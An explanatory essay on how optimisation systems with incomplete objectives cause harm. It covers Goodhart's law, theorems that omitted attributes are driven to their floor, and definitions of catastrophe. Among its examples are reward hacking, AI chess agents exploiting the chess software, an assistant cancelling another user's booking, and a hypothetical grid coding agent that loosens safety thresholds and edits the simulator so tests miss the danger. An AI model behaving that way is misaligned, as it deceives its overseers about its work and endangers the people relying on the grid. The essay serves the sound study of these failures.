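# Objective functions and extreme risk: how optimisation systems in defence and power grids can cause catastrophe by leaving something out

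## What an objective function is and what it can leave out

An objective function is a formula that gives every possible decision a score. An optimisation system is software that searches for the decision with the best score. Companies and public bodies use such systems to route vehicles, schedule staff, trade shares and set the output of power stations. The method works well when the formula covers what matters. If the formula leaves something important out, the system can work exactly as designed and still do damage, because the score does not distinguish harmful decisions from harmless ones. The damage is often modest, but it can be severe in defence and electricity supply, where the formula may omit a rival's retaliation or a grid's vulnerability to attack.

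### The parts of an optimisation system

*Convex Optimization*, a widely used course text by Boyd and Vandenberghe, gives the standard notation. Solving an optimisation problem means finding the *x* that minimises f₀(*x*), subject to fᵢ(*x*) ≤ 0 and gᵢ(*x*) = 0. The decision variables, *x*, are the quantities the system may set. The user specifies the objective, f₀, and the remaining functions, which define constraints that a decision must meet however well it scores on the objective. A working system also needs a model of the world that predicts the consequences of each *x*, and a search algorithm that finds a good *x* in reasonable time.

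A hypothetical delivery planner chooses a scooter rider's route from a warehouse to a customer. The decision variable is the route. The objective is travel time in minutes, which the planner tries to minimise. The constraints are that the route must use only roads open to scooters and arrive within the promised window. The model of the world is a street map with a predicted travel time for each stretch of road. The search procedure is a shortest-path method such as Dijkstra's algorithm, which works outward from the start and keeps the quickest route it has found to each junction.

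Suppose two routes meet the constraints. The main road takes 23 minutes and has a crash risk of 1 on some agreed scale. An unlit back road takes 21 minutes and has a risk of 3. The planner picks the back road, and it would do the same if the risk were 300.

A designer can include danger in the objective by scoring each route as minutes + λ × risk, where λ is the number of minutes of delay worth accepting to avoid one unit of risk. The main road then scores 23 + λ and the back road 21 + 3λ, so the main road scores better once λ exceeds 1. Leaving risk out is the same as setting λ to zero, a choice few designers would defend if asked. *Resilient Routing* (2026) describes a delivery system of this type, which adds a penalty to the cost function of an ordinary Dijkstra solver without changing the algorithm, although the penalty is for the risk of congestion, not injury.

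The alternative is a constraint. *Where Should Robotaxis Operate?* (2026) tests a cap on left turns, where many junction crashes happen. It plans a robotaxi service for each day of May 2024 with and without the cap, then compares the profit and the demand served. A tighter cap makes routes safer but reduces flexibility. The cap applies no matter how much time a forbidden route would save, but it does not make the system favour a very safe route over one that only just qualifies.

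On real roads, the fastest route can be more dangerous than a slower one. Texas A&M Engineering's *Navigation tools could steer drivers to shortest but not safest route* (2022) reports a study of more than 29,000 road segments linking five metropolitan areas in Texas. In that study, a route that cut travel time by 8% could raise the risk of a crash by 23%. But between Austin and Houston, drivers would have had to accept an 11% longer journey for a 1% fall in the daily probability of a crash, which many careful people would decline.

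### What the designers want and what the system has

The proxy objective is the one the system actually has. It stands in for the true objective, which is what the designers or the public want overall, including what nobody wrote down. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) illustrates both with a set of miniature test worlds for learning software. In one of them, the software earns reward only for reaching a goal square, and a box stands in the way. A separate performance function grades the software by taking the reward and subtracting 5 points if the box ends up against a wall, or 10 if it ends up in a corner, where nothing can move it again. The reward is the proxy objective, and the performance function represents the true objective, which nobody has as a ready-made function outside a toy world.

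An omitted attribute is something people care about that appears in neither the proxy objective nor the constraints. In the delivery example, it is the rider's safety. A side effect is a change the system causes that its objective does not score, such as the extra scooters it puts on an unlit road. A second-order consequence happens when other people or systems react to the first effect. If the company bases its promised delivery times on the planner's fast routes, riders may start jumping red lights to keep up. Inspecting the routes would not reveal this, because no route contains an instruction to jump a light.

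There is some evidence that this happens. *Algorithm-Driven Delivery and Urban Traffic Externalities* (2026) used the staggered rollout of China's dominant delivery platform to compare places before and after it arrived, and found that its entry significantly increased traffic accidents. The proposed explanation is that rigid arrival times make couriers feel they are already losing, which pushes them to take risks. Entry also puts more couriers on the road, which could raise accidents even if nobody hurries, but the effect was larger where customers were impatient and riders financially vulnerable, which fits the pressure explanation better. *NYC delivery workers injured at more than five times the national rate* (2026), an announcement from the City University of New York's public health school, reports a survey in which workers blame the apps' control over the pace of work. Such a survey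 cannot separate the apps' share of the injuries from the ordinary hazards of riding through a city all day.

In January 2026, delivery firms in India dropped their "10-minute delivery" promises after the labour ministry raised concerns about rider safety, according to The Independent's *Why India is asking its super-fast delivery services to slow down*. Riders interviewed for Outlook India's *Our Situation Won’t Change Unless Delivery Platforms Address Pay Security* felt some relief, but said that delays still triggered warnings and that the algorithm still rewarded speed. They cannot see the code, so they were inferring the objective from their alerts and pay. If they are right, the companies changed their advertising but not the proxy their systems optimise.

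### Goodhart's law and its four variants

A proxy can look reliable for years and fail once a system starts to optimise it. The British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy in 1975, observed that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The popular version of Goodhart's law, quoted in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), is that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. How badly a proxy fails depends partly on optimisation pressure, meaning how thoroughly the system searches for high-scoring decisions. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms of failure that the popular version does not distinguish.

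Regressional Goodhart arises whenever a measure is imperfect. Suppose the measure is M = G + noise, where G is the goal. Choosing the option with the highest M selects partly for high G and partly for high noise, so the chosen option's G tends to be lower than its M suggests. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. The effect is unavoidable but often mild. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* shows that it stays weak when the errors follow a bell curve. If very large errors are common enough, and more common than very large values of the goal, M and G become negatively correlated among the top scorers. Searching harder for a high M then makes the result worse.

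In extremal Goodhart, optimisation moves the system into conditions where the old relationship between the measure and the goal no longer holds. A wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was built for, so a rule linking measured wind to storm damage fails in the worst storms.

Causal Goodhart occurs when intervening breaks the link between a proxy and the goal. For example, if an operator uses a map of wind speeds to site a large number of windmills, the windmills will slow the wind and make the map inaccurate. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) sketches a machine learning version. If informative answers also tend to be long, a system that learns to use length as its score will produce longer answers that are no better.

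Adversarial Goodhart involves other people who have their own goals. The usual example, which may be a legend, comes from colonial India, where the British paid a bounty for dead cobras and some residents bred cobras to collect it.

A blog post, *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, objects that the scheme's "adversarial" category is too broad to be much use and that "regressional" does not seem to be what Goodhart had in mind. The complaint about breadth is partly justified for defence and power grids, where a state that retaliates and a hacker who hijacks appliances would both count as adversarial although they work in quite different ways.

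Manheim and Garrabrant also consider omission, where several factors determine the goal but the metric relates to only some of them. If the missing factor behaves like ordinary noise, it makes regressional Goodhart worse. If it behaves differently, for instance by staying negligible in normal conditions and growing sharply outside them, the result is extremal Goodhart. An adversary can also find a factor that never varied while the designers were observing the system, and change it.

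### Telling a bad objective from other faults

An optimisation system can cause harm for reasons unrelated to its objective. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a failure-mode analysis published by Sienicki and Sienicki in October 2026, offers a test for whether the objective is at fault. G_H is the value of a course of action according to a stated human objective, and G_S is its value according to the criterion the system uses. If G_S equals G_H multiplied by a positive constant, plus another constant, the two values can differ but still rank every option identically, so they lead to the same choice. The criterion is defective when at least one of the options that score best on G_S is unacceptable by the human standard. Even then, permissions or other safeguards can block the choice before it causes harm.

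They also prove that if G_S and G_H never differ by more than ε for any available option, the system's choice scores at most 2ε below the best possible choice, measured by G_H. The best option by G_H loses at most ε when it is scored by G_S instead. The system's choice scores at least as well on G_S, and switching back to G_H lowers its score by at most another ε.

The result depends on the words "any available option". In the two-route example, if the company would accept two minutes of delay to avoid each unit of risk, the main road has a true cost of 25 and the back road 27, so the planner's choice is only 2 worse. If a 20-minute short cut across an unguarded railway line is then added, with a risk of 40, the planner switches to it and the true cost jumps to 100. A test on the two original roads would have found nothing alarming. Sienicki and Sienicki make the general point that an error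 can look small on tested examples and be much larger for the options that optimisation reaches.

A system with a sound objective can still fail in other ways, and each needs a different repair. If the planner's score includes crash risk but its risk estimates come from daytime data and fail at night, the fault is in learning. If the planner chooses the right road but the app freezes halfway, the fault is in execution. If a manager knowingly sends riders through a flooded district, the software works as instructed and the fault is in its use. Sienicki and Sienicki warn against automatically blaming the objective, partly because a system that learned from a reward does not necessarily maximise that reward once it is running. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, adds that a system with a perfect objective can still go wrong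 if the people in charge cannot check its output.

### Why designers leave things out

An objective function can leave out an attribute because it is hard to measure. The Texas researchers proposed a navigation system that would recommend the safest route. According to Texas A&M Engineering, it would need data from local and federal road agencies, live reports of traffic and incidents, and better crash prediction than anyone had. Data on travel time is far easier to get, so a designer with poor data on danger will tend to optimise travel time.

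Other attributes are left out because they are the responsibility of another department, or of nobody in the company. A routing team is responsible for delivery times, while the cost of an injury may fall on an insurer, a hospital or a rider who works as an independent contractor. UCLA Anderson Review's *Fining drivers hasn’t worked. A model suggests penalizing the delivery app companies* describes how Chinese cities imposed stiff fines on drivers, but collisions kept rising because drivers worried less about a possible fine than about the penalty for a late delivery. The working paper it reports on recommends penalising the platform, which sets the delivery time. LaCroix treats this as a separate source of misalignment, in which a system achieves one group's goals at the expense of another's, and better engineering will not settle whose interests should count.

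An objective function can also leave out things its designers never thought of. *Optimizing delivery for quick commerce factoring qualitative assessment of generated routes* (2025) surveyed twenty delivery workers in and around Bengaluru about the problems they met on the job. Their answers led to software checks for things that are obvious to a rider: whether a route crosses a body of water or a railway line, or runs through a pedestrian area or a park.

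Designers also leave things out on purpose, to keep the problem solvable. Boyd and Vandenberghe answer "generally, no" to the question of whether one can solve an optimisation problem. The exception is the convex problem, roughly one whose objective is shaped like a bowl, so that any low point is the lowest. For other problems, the time needed to find the true optimum can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. A term for crash risk that jumps at each junction, or depends on what every other rider is doing, may turn a calculation that takes milliseconds into one that in practice never finishes, so the designer cuts the term or replaces it with a smoother one.

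These are all legitimate reasons to leave something out, and every usable model leaves out most of the world. As Sienicki and Sienicki point out, an incomplete specification is not necessarily unsafe. Its safety depends on the task, the surroundings and the actions available to the system.

### From Wiener to "Concrete Problems"

Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics, raised this worry in a lecture in December 1959, which *Science* printed the following May as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). He expected learning machines to take over the planning of push-button war. They would have to learn from war games, because fighting enough real wars to train them would wipe out humanity. If the rules for winning the game did not match what the country wanted, the machine might well find a policy that won on points at the cost of national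 survival. His civilian example was a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, which bankrupts its owner by making more bottles than it can sell. He thought speed made the danger worse, because a fast machine could finish before anyone understood what it was doing. People had therefore better be sure that the purpose they put into the machine was the one they really desired and not "a colorful imitation of it".

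In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) turned the warning into a research agenda. They sorted accidents by whether they came from a wrong objective, an objective that was impractical to evaluate often, or a problem in the learning process. They thought talk of superintelligent machines had made the discussion needlessly speculative, so they used the example of an imaginary office robot. If the robot is rewarded only for moving a box across a room, it will probably knock over a vase in its path. A designer can add a penalty for knocking over the vase, but the room also has electrical sockets and walls, and nobody can list every possible disruption. They argued that an objective covering only one aspect of the environment gives no weight to the rest, so a system may cause major disruption for even a tiny gain on its task. Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell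 later formalised this argument mathematically, and *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) cites their work as a link between Goodhart's law and catastrophe.

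## Why an omitted quantity is pushed to its worst value

The imaginary office robot breaks a vase because the vase is in its path. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives a more general reason to expect harm to whatever an objective omits, which is that maintaining it uses resources that could raise the score instead. In a simple model where attributes compete for resources, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a system optimising an incomplete objective will eventually drive everything the objective omits to its lowest possible value. Whether people end up worse off depends on how low that value is and how well off they were at the start.

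### The model

The state of the world is a list of L numbers, s = (s₁, …, s_L), one for each attribute that people value. A true utility function, U, represents the true objective by turning this list into a single score. U rises whenever any attribute rises, so crash risk would have to be entered as safety.

The attributes draw on the same limited resources. A cost function, C, represents this limit. It rises with every attribute, and a state s is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0. Each attribute i has a minimum value, bᵢ.

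The designer cannot list everything people value, so the proxy objective covers only J of the L attributes (J < L). The proxy rises with the value of each attribute it covers. The system moves from a starting state through other feasible states and eventually brings the proxy as high as it can go. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume nothing else about the route, so their theorems do not depend on the search algorithm.

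Their example is a service that recommends posts or videos. Its designers care about ad revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. Revenue is easy to measure, but community well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers put revenue and engagement in the proxy and leave out diversity and well-being. All four goals compete for users' attention and for space on the screen.

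### The first theorem and its proof

By Theorem 1, if the system settles at some state s*, then every omitted attribute k is at its floor, so s*ₖ = bₖ.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the system has settled, with the proxy as high as it can go, but some omitted attribute k is still above its floor. Lower k by a small amount ε. The proxy stays the same, because it does not cover k, but the cost falls, because cost rises and falls with every attribute. Now spend the saving on an attribute j that the proxy does cover, raising it by a small amount δ. The new state is

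s′ = s* − εeₖ + δeⱼ,

where eₖ and eⱼ stand for one unit of each attribute. If δ is small enough, s′ is feasible, and its proxy score is higher than that of s*. But s* was supposed to have the highest proxy score, so k cannot have been above its floor.

The argument applies to any amount of the omitted attribute above the floor, however small, so the attribute falls all the way to the floor.

### A worked example

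In the recommendation example, true utility is the sum of the four attributes, and the sum of their squares may not exceed 100. Suppose that no attribute can fall below 0 and that the service starts with revenue and engagement at 1 each and diversity and well-being at 7 each. The squares add up to exactly 100, so one attribute can rise only if another falls. The proxy is 2 and true utility is 16.

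The system now raises revenue and engagement together and takes the resources equally from diversity and well-being. If revenue and engagement are each *a*, diversity and well-being are each √(50 − *a*²), and true utility is 2*a* + 2√(50 − *a*²).

| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.40 | 6 | 18.81 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
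| 6 | 3.74 | 12 | 19.48 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

Early results look good because the service starts with very little revenue and engagement, and at that point a small gain in revenue reduces diversity by only a seventh as much. When all four attributes reach 5, the loss equals the gain. When revenue reaches 7, the loss is seven times the gain, but the system keeps making the trade because only the gain appears in its score. The last 0.14 increase in the proxy lowers true utility by 1.86.

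A designer who checked the proxy and true utility until the proxy reached 10, about two-thirds of the way to its maximum, would have seen both rise every time. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found that true utility eventually fell below its starting level whichever two of the four attributes they put in the proxy.

Developers of language models see a similar curve. They often train a reward model to score answers in place of human judges, then optimise the language model against it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how these scores keep rising during training while actual quality, measured by separate tests or by people, eventually gets worse. The cause may not be the same, because a reward model can also fail by scoring unfamiliar answers wrongly, even if it leaves no attribute out.

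### How much depends on the floor

True utility in the example ends only 1.86 below where it began, because diversity and well-being cannot go below 0. If their floor were 4, revenue and engagement would stop at 5.83 each and true utility would end at 19.66, well above its starting value. The break-even floor is 1, and any lower floor gives a net loss.

A limit on the sum of squares doesn't work for floors below zero, because the square of a negative number is positive and would count toward the limit. The philosopher Sven Neth uses a formula that avoids this in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026). True utility is the sum of two attributes, *x* and *y*, and the proxy is *x* alone. A state is feasible if 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. With a floor of 0, maximising the proxy lowers *y* to 0 and brings *x* to about 4.25, so true utility is also about 4.25. That is less than the 6 of a world that started at (3,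 3), but slightly more than the 4 of one that started at (2, 2).

If the floor for *y* is lowered to −10, the system reduces *y* by another ten units, even though this raises *x* only from 4.25 to 4.32, and true utility ends at −5.68. With a floor of −100, it ends at −95.68.

Theorem 2 generalises this. It concerns the set of states that satisfy the resource constraint and have a true utility of at least *u*. If this set is compact for every *u*, then optimising any incomplete proxy will eventually bring true utility down to any given level or below, however low that level is, provided the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. If the set is not compact for some *u*, the system can fully optimise some incomplete proxy without true utility staying below that *u*.

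The set of states with true utility of at least *u* is compact if it includes its own edges and does not stretch to infinity. In practice, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction either runs out of resources or makes things worse than *u*. The proof uses compactness to find the state in the set with the highest proxy score. From there, the system can still raise the proxy by taking a little more from an omitted attribute, if the floor allows it. Any state with a higher proxy score must lie outside the set, so its true utility is below *u*.

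Diminishing returns are the usual reason the condition holds. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that it holds if the benefit from each extra unit of resource shrinks towards zero as an attribute grows, the attributes contribute separately to both utility and resource use, and the resources needed for a further unit never become negligible. The condition fails if gains in one attribute can make up for unlimited losses in another, as in Neth's example, where the resource limit is *x* + *y* ≤ 5 and true utility is *x* + 2*y*. Giving up a unit of *x* allows another unit of *y*, which is worth twice as much. Optimising *y* alone drives *x* to its minimum, as Theorem 1 requires, but this is also the best feasible state.

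Neth thinks compactness is the wrong condition, for two reasons. It is too weak because it guarantees a loss only if the floor is low enough, and the real floor may not be. It is also too strong because it rules out any true utility function with a lowest possible value, and a proxy can surely do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

He proposes a condition called Actual Balance. It holds when some omitted attribute is above its floor today and every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than today's. Theorem 1 then implies a net loss without relying on compactness. This condition is easier to apply, since a designer can ask whether losing a particular thing completely would outweigh anything the system could gain. But a proxy can do harm even where Actual Balance fails. In the recommendation example, the other three attributes could total 17.32 with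 only diversity at 0, which beats the starting 16, and the same is true with only well-being at 0, so the net loss comes from losing both.

### What happens when the assumptions fail

The proof of Theorem 1 requires the omitted attribute to compete for resources. If diverse content took up no attention or screen space, cutting it would free no resources, so optimisation would not push it down, though it could still change by accident. Competition may also start only later. A service that started at (1, 1, 5, 5) would have spare resources and could raise revenue and engagement to 5 each without changing the other two attributes. True utility would rise from 12 to 20 before the attributes began to compete.

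An omitted attribute can even rise along with the proxy. A well-maintained scooter is both faster and safer, so a delivery company that cared only about speed would still pay for some maintenance. The model excludes such cases by assuming that more of any attribute always requires more resources. Once the company has run out of improvements that help both speed and safety, the remaining ways to save time, such as jumping red lights, make deliveries less safe. Neth suggests this is one reason why correlations between a proxy and a goal disappear under optimisation. However, according to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), a proxy can stay useful even under strong optimisation if extreme values are more common in the goal than in the proxy's errors.

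Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also assume that the system gives omitted attributes no weight. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, relax this assumption. In their model, an AI agent divides a fixed amount of effort among several qualities, and its behaviour depends partly on its score and partly on how far it has absorbed its designers' real goal. Unmeasured qualities then get too little effort, but not necessarily none. The idea comes from the economists Holmström and Milgrom, who showed in 1991 that workers shift effort away from tasks that are hard to measure. If the recommendation system gave diversity and well-being half the weight of revenue and engagement, it would settle at a true utility of 18.97, well above its starting value.

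Finally, the system might stop early. As Neth points out, Theorem 1 describes only where optimisation ends, not how fast the system gets there. Stopping the recommendation system at a proxy of 10 would produce the best state available. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove a related result they call Goldilocks' law, in which the right limit on optimisation gives a better outcome than the starting point. But it is hard to know when to stop, because nothing special happens to the proxy at 10. There may also be little time to stop, because ordinary software can find the exact optimum of a convex problem on every run, possibly in less than a second.

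### Whether the model applies to real systems

The machine learning conference NeurIPS accepted *Consequences of Misaligned AI* in 2020 and published the reviews. The first reviewer accepted the mathematics but said that the assumptions about everything rising together were "doing a lot of work". This reviewer also found the setting too restricted to apply directly to any real problem in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which software learns from rewards. The third reviewer was more positive and welcomed a formal version of a point that the computer scientist Stuart Russell had made informally.

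The fourth reviewer objected to the paper's whole set-up because it assumed an AI system that could perform arbitrary tasks, which no system of the time could do. The reviewer argued that real designers build a system for a specific job and test its objective before relying on it. The reviewer also doubted that a fixed list of numbers, combined into one score, could represent human preferences. The conference's meta-review acknowledged the concern about current applications but recommended the paper for "formalizing accepted lore".

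Part of the fourth reviewer's objection is out of date. Wang and Huang treat agents that use many software tools as a present-day problem, and argue that such agents make omissions more likely. Each tool needs at least one check, and so does each pair that interacts. If every pair interacts, 10 tools need at least 55 checks and 20 tools need at least 210. A team that can build five checks per tool would have 50 of the 55 but only 100 of the 210.

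Narrow systems are also less safe than the objection implies. The proof applies to any system with a score, a shared resource and an attribute the score omits, and a delivery planner can have all three. Testing will catch the problem only if the testers measure the omitted attribute and push the system as hard as its users will.

The first reviewer's doubt is harder to answer, because real attributes do not all trade off smoothly against one another and nobody has a cost function for a city or a country. The theorem is therefore a poor way to predict how much damage a particular system will do. It is more useful for identifying what is at risk, which is anything that uses time, money or capacity that the objective rewards the system for saving.

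### The proposed remedies

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first remedy is an objective that refers to the full state of the world. The system must hold every attribute omitted from the proxy at its starting value while it improves the others. Any gain in the proxy is then an equal gain in true utility, provided the proxy matches how people would value the covered attributes if everything else stayed the same.

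Holding the unlisted attributes constant can be very restrictive. From (1, 1, 7, 7) the recommendation system could not move at all, because every resource is already in use, although from (1, 1, 5, 5) it could reach the ideal state. The system must also hold steady a large set of attributes that nobody has listed, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell admit is difficult. Impact penalties, which discourage change in general, are one attempt to approximate this. The third NeurIPS reviewer pointed out that holding everything constant may not be desirable, because if a tree is growing and its height is not in the proxy, the system has to keep cutting it back.

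Putting every attribute into the objective is not enough if the trade-offs between them are wrong, as Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) show in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*. They describe a restaurant system that values both meals served and customer satisfaction, but weighs them so badly that it gives up satisfaction entirely to serve more meals. They prove that such objectives exist but do not show that they are likely. In the recommendation example, a system that gave diversity and well-being a tenth of their proper weight would end at a true utility of 15.48, slightly below where it started. With half the proper weight it would do fairly well, so the weights need not be perfect.

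The second remedy is to update the proxy as the world changes. At regular intervals the designer looks at the current state and either sends the system a new proxy or switches it off. The designer should choose the J attributes with the highest sensitivity, meaning the most extra true utility per extra unit of resource:

sensitivity of attribute i = (∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ).

In the recommendation example, the sensitivity is 1/(2sᵢ). It starts at 1/2 for revenue and engagement and at 1/14 for the other two attributes, so the original proxy is right at first. The proxy stops being right when all four attributes reach 5.

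The method requires a system that does not waste resources. If the system might sacrifice a lot of diversity for a tiny amount of revenue, the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately. It must also change the world slowly compared with how often people check. If revenue and engagement each rise by 1 a day, true utility peaks on day four and is back to 16 on day six. A daily review would catch the peak, but a weekly one would find that utility had already fallen to 14.14. A contributor to the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, noted that the frequency of updates matters even when every change is reversible. Finally, the system must not interfere with the updates.

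The most demanding requirement is that the designer must know both true utility and the cost function to calculate sensitivities. The third reviewer objected that anyone who knew true utility could simply use it as the objective. Neth agrees, and suggests a less demanding version in which people need to know only whether things are getting better or worse, and stop the system if things get worse. Even that can be hard, because harm may appear late or have some other cause.

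Combining the two remedies gives the best result in theory. At each step the proxy covers only the most and the least sensitive attributes, and the system holds the rest fixed. From (1, 1, 7, 7), it could first trade diversity for revenue, giving (5, 1, 5, 7), then trade well-being for engagement, giving (5, 5, 5, 5), the best possible state. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this method always converges to an optimum if true utility and the cost function are suitably curved, but it has the practical difficulties of both remedies.

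*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) provides some experimental evidence on updating. The researchers trained a small language model against a proxy reward model, collected new judgements of its answers, retrained the reward model and repeated the cycle four times. A much larger reward model played the part of the human judges. The gap between the proxy and the judges' standard tended to shrink with each round, especially when the researchers kept the data from earlier rounds. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a small gap remained after the fourth under every method they tried. The simulated judges applied the complete standard every time, but human judges cannot apply an attribute they have overlooked, and updating will not restore it if they miss it in every round.

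## When the harm is catastrophic and when it is small

The theorem on omitted attributes predicts which way an incomplete objective shifts outcomes, but in most known cases people have lost very little. *Take Goodhart Seriously* describes a program that learned to play CoastRunners, a racing video game, by circling endlessly to collect points instead of finishing the race. It also describes language models that were told to beat a chess program and, once they judged it too strong, often exploited flaws in the chess software to register a win. Liming Zhu of CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, gives a more everyday example. A user asked an AI assistant to move them up the waiting list for a gym class, and the assistant cancelled somebody else's booking.

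These failures led to a lost race, some lost chess games and a lost place in a gym class. The software could affect little else, and the mistakes were easy to notice. Marklund and colleagues agree that most documented cases are benign and that designers can usually repair the objective afterwards. They are concerned with much more capable systems in complex surroundings, where there are too many possible failures to rule out in advance and some are catastrophic.

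### A scale for catastrophe

A useful definition of catastrophe has to separate a broken vase from a ruined city. Theoretical work often measures a system against the best possible result, but a system can fall short of that and still leave everyone better off. The worst possible result is also a poor yardstick, because only a malicious system would aim for it, whereas a system with an incomplete objective does harm as a by-product. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) propose two other reference points in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*.

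Baseline value is how well things go, by the true objective, if nobody deploys the system. It includes whatever improvements people would go on to make without it. Orthogonal value is how well things go in a world that has nothing to do with what people want. Formally, it is the expected value of a sequence of states that is statistically independent of people's preferences and has the simplest possible distribution, meaning the one that the shortest computer program can describe. A system's performance, V, is η-catastrophic, for η between 0 and 1, if

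V ≤ η × orthogonal value + (1 − η) × baseline value.

Breaking the vase lowers V slightly below the baseline, so η is close to 0. When η = 1, the system has destroyed everything that made the baseline better than an arbitrary world.

The paper illustrates this with Minecraft, a video game in which players build things out of blocks. Its example world has a billion cells, each holding one of 440 kinds of block. A 12-character Python expression can describe a world in which every arrangement is equally likely. A random arrangement will almost certainly contain no parks or sophisticated buildings, so someone who had spent years building a city would lose all of it. It will also almost certainly not contain the city that person would hate most. For someone with a phobia of spiders, that might be a city where every building looks like a giant spider. Orthogonal value is therefore far below baseline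 but far above the worst case. Cross and colleagues use a harsher definition, in which a fully catastrophic objective leads to the worst possible value.

In a smaller example on a 48-by-48 grid, the baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0. About 4.1 of the 7.8 comes from the good position people have already reached, and the other 3.7 comes from improvements they would make on their own. A system that lowered the value to 3.9 would be 0.5-catastrophic.

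Because V is an average over all possible outcomes, the definition can understate the risk of unlikely disasters in defence and electricity. A system with a 1% chance of bringing the world down to orthogonal value, and a 99% chance of leaving it at baseline, is only 0.01-catastrophic. When the main worry is an unlikely disaster, an analyst needs to look at the severe outcomes separately.

### How much a safe objective must specify

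An objective can score actions, as when a company trains software to imitate its best engineers. It can also score outcomes, as when the company rewards the software for fewer power cuts, however it achieves them. Marklund and colleagues call objectives that score outcomes consequentialist. These are attractive because a designer can ask for a cure for cancer without knowing how to find one, but they also allow methods the designer would never have approved.

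In March 2026, Marklund and colleagues proved a lower bound on the information that such an objective must contain to be safe. In their model, the designer first writes the proxy objective. The system then learns exactly how its surroundings work and picks the plan with the highest expected proxy score.

The analysis uses two reference points similar to the later concepts of baseline and orthogonal value. Contemporary value is the best result a plan can achieve without using any information about the surroundings or people's preferences. Primordial value is the best result a perfectly informed system can achieve when its objective contains no information about those preferences. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold that the analyst sets between the two.

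The difference between acting at random and maximising a random score is easiest to see with a robot. If an untrained robot sends random signals to its joints, it will fall over and lie there. A superintelligent robot that maximises a random score will do everything it can to bring about the highest-scoring arrangement of the world, which may look nothing like the present one. Random behaviour is safe in this example because large changes to the world take skill. Marklund and colleagues later dropped primordial value from their definition because it relies on a guess about what a system with an unrelated goal would achieve.

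The March theorem says that if performance is to stay at or above the safety threshold, then

I ≥ (1/p) × D(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2).

I is the information, in bits, that the proxy carries about the true objective. To convey it in a fixed-length message, the designer needs at least I bits, whether the message is code or a set of human judgements. V† is the safety threshold, V̄ is the primordial value and σ̄ is the standard deviation of the primordial result. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how different two probability distributions are. Here it compares two biased coins, one that lands heads with probability V† and one that does so with probability V̄ + σ̄/2. A capable system that tried to bring about a given outcome would succeed with some probability, and p is the highest such probability across all outcomes.

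A simplified case illustrates the two factors. Suppose every outcome is either safe or unsafe, and only one in 1,000 is safe. The outcomes fall at random into a million groups, only one of which is attainable. The designer does not know which, so the objective has to work for all of them. The system will find the attainable group and choose the highest-scoring outcome in it. For that outcome to be safe at least half the time, the objective must contain about 4 bits of information per group, or about 4 million bits in total. Here 1/p is the number of groups, and D is the number of bits per group.

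Four million bits is only half a megabyte, so the theorem alone does not show that a safe objective is out of reach. Whether it is depends on how rare safe outcomes are and how hard it is to predict which ones will be attainable. Marklund and colleagues think the total number of bits is prohibitive for software that manages a company's code. In their example, an outcome is a complete record of future requests, data and test logs. Each record might take terabytes to specify, and the objective might have to cover millions or billions of them. This probably overstates the problem, because D counts the bits needed to pick out a safe record, which can be far fewer than the bits needed to write one out in full if many records are equally safe.

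### The agent that maintains grid software

Marklund and colleagues apply their argument to a hypothetical coding agent that develops and maintains the software for a power grid. If the agent does nothing, the grid continues to be managed as it is now. If it acts at random, it will rarely produce a change that the utility's engineers would accept, so it will probably cause a few minor disruptions at worst.

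Now suppose the agent is highly capable, and its score depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes regular simulation tests. Most outages happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold and protective equipment shuts down part of the grid. The agent loosens the thresholds, and outages fall. The simulation tests might reveal the extra risk, so the agent changes the simulator too. Both parts of the score now look excellent, but the grid is at serious risk of a catastrophic blackout. Marklund and colleagues compare this with reports of real coding agents that modified the tests meant to check their work.

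Some invented figures show why the utility might not notice. Suppose the grid has ten short outages a year, costing $1 million each, and a 0.1% yearly chance of a blackout costing $1 billion. Looser thresholds prevent nine of the ten outages but raise the yearly chance of the blackout to 2%, so the expected cost rises from $11 million to $21 million a year. Yet there is a 90% chance of no blackout in the first five years, during which the agent will look very successful.

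The utility could forbid changes to the thresholds, but a rule against one failure doesn't prevent the others that nobody has listed, as with the office robot and its vase.

In the example, loosening the thresholds takes less ability than changing the simulator. Even a simple optimiser would loosen them if its designers had made them decision variables. Changing the simulator requires a system that can edit code and work out what the tests measure.

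### Goldilocks' law and the breaking point

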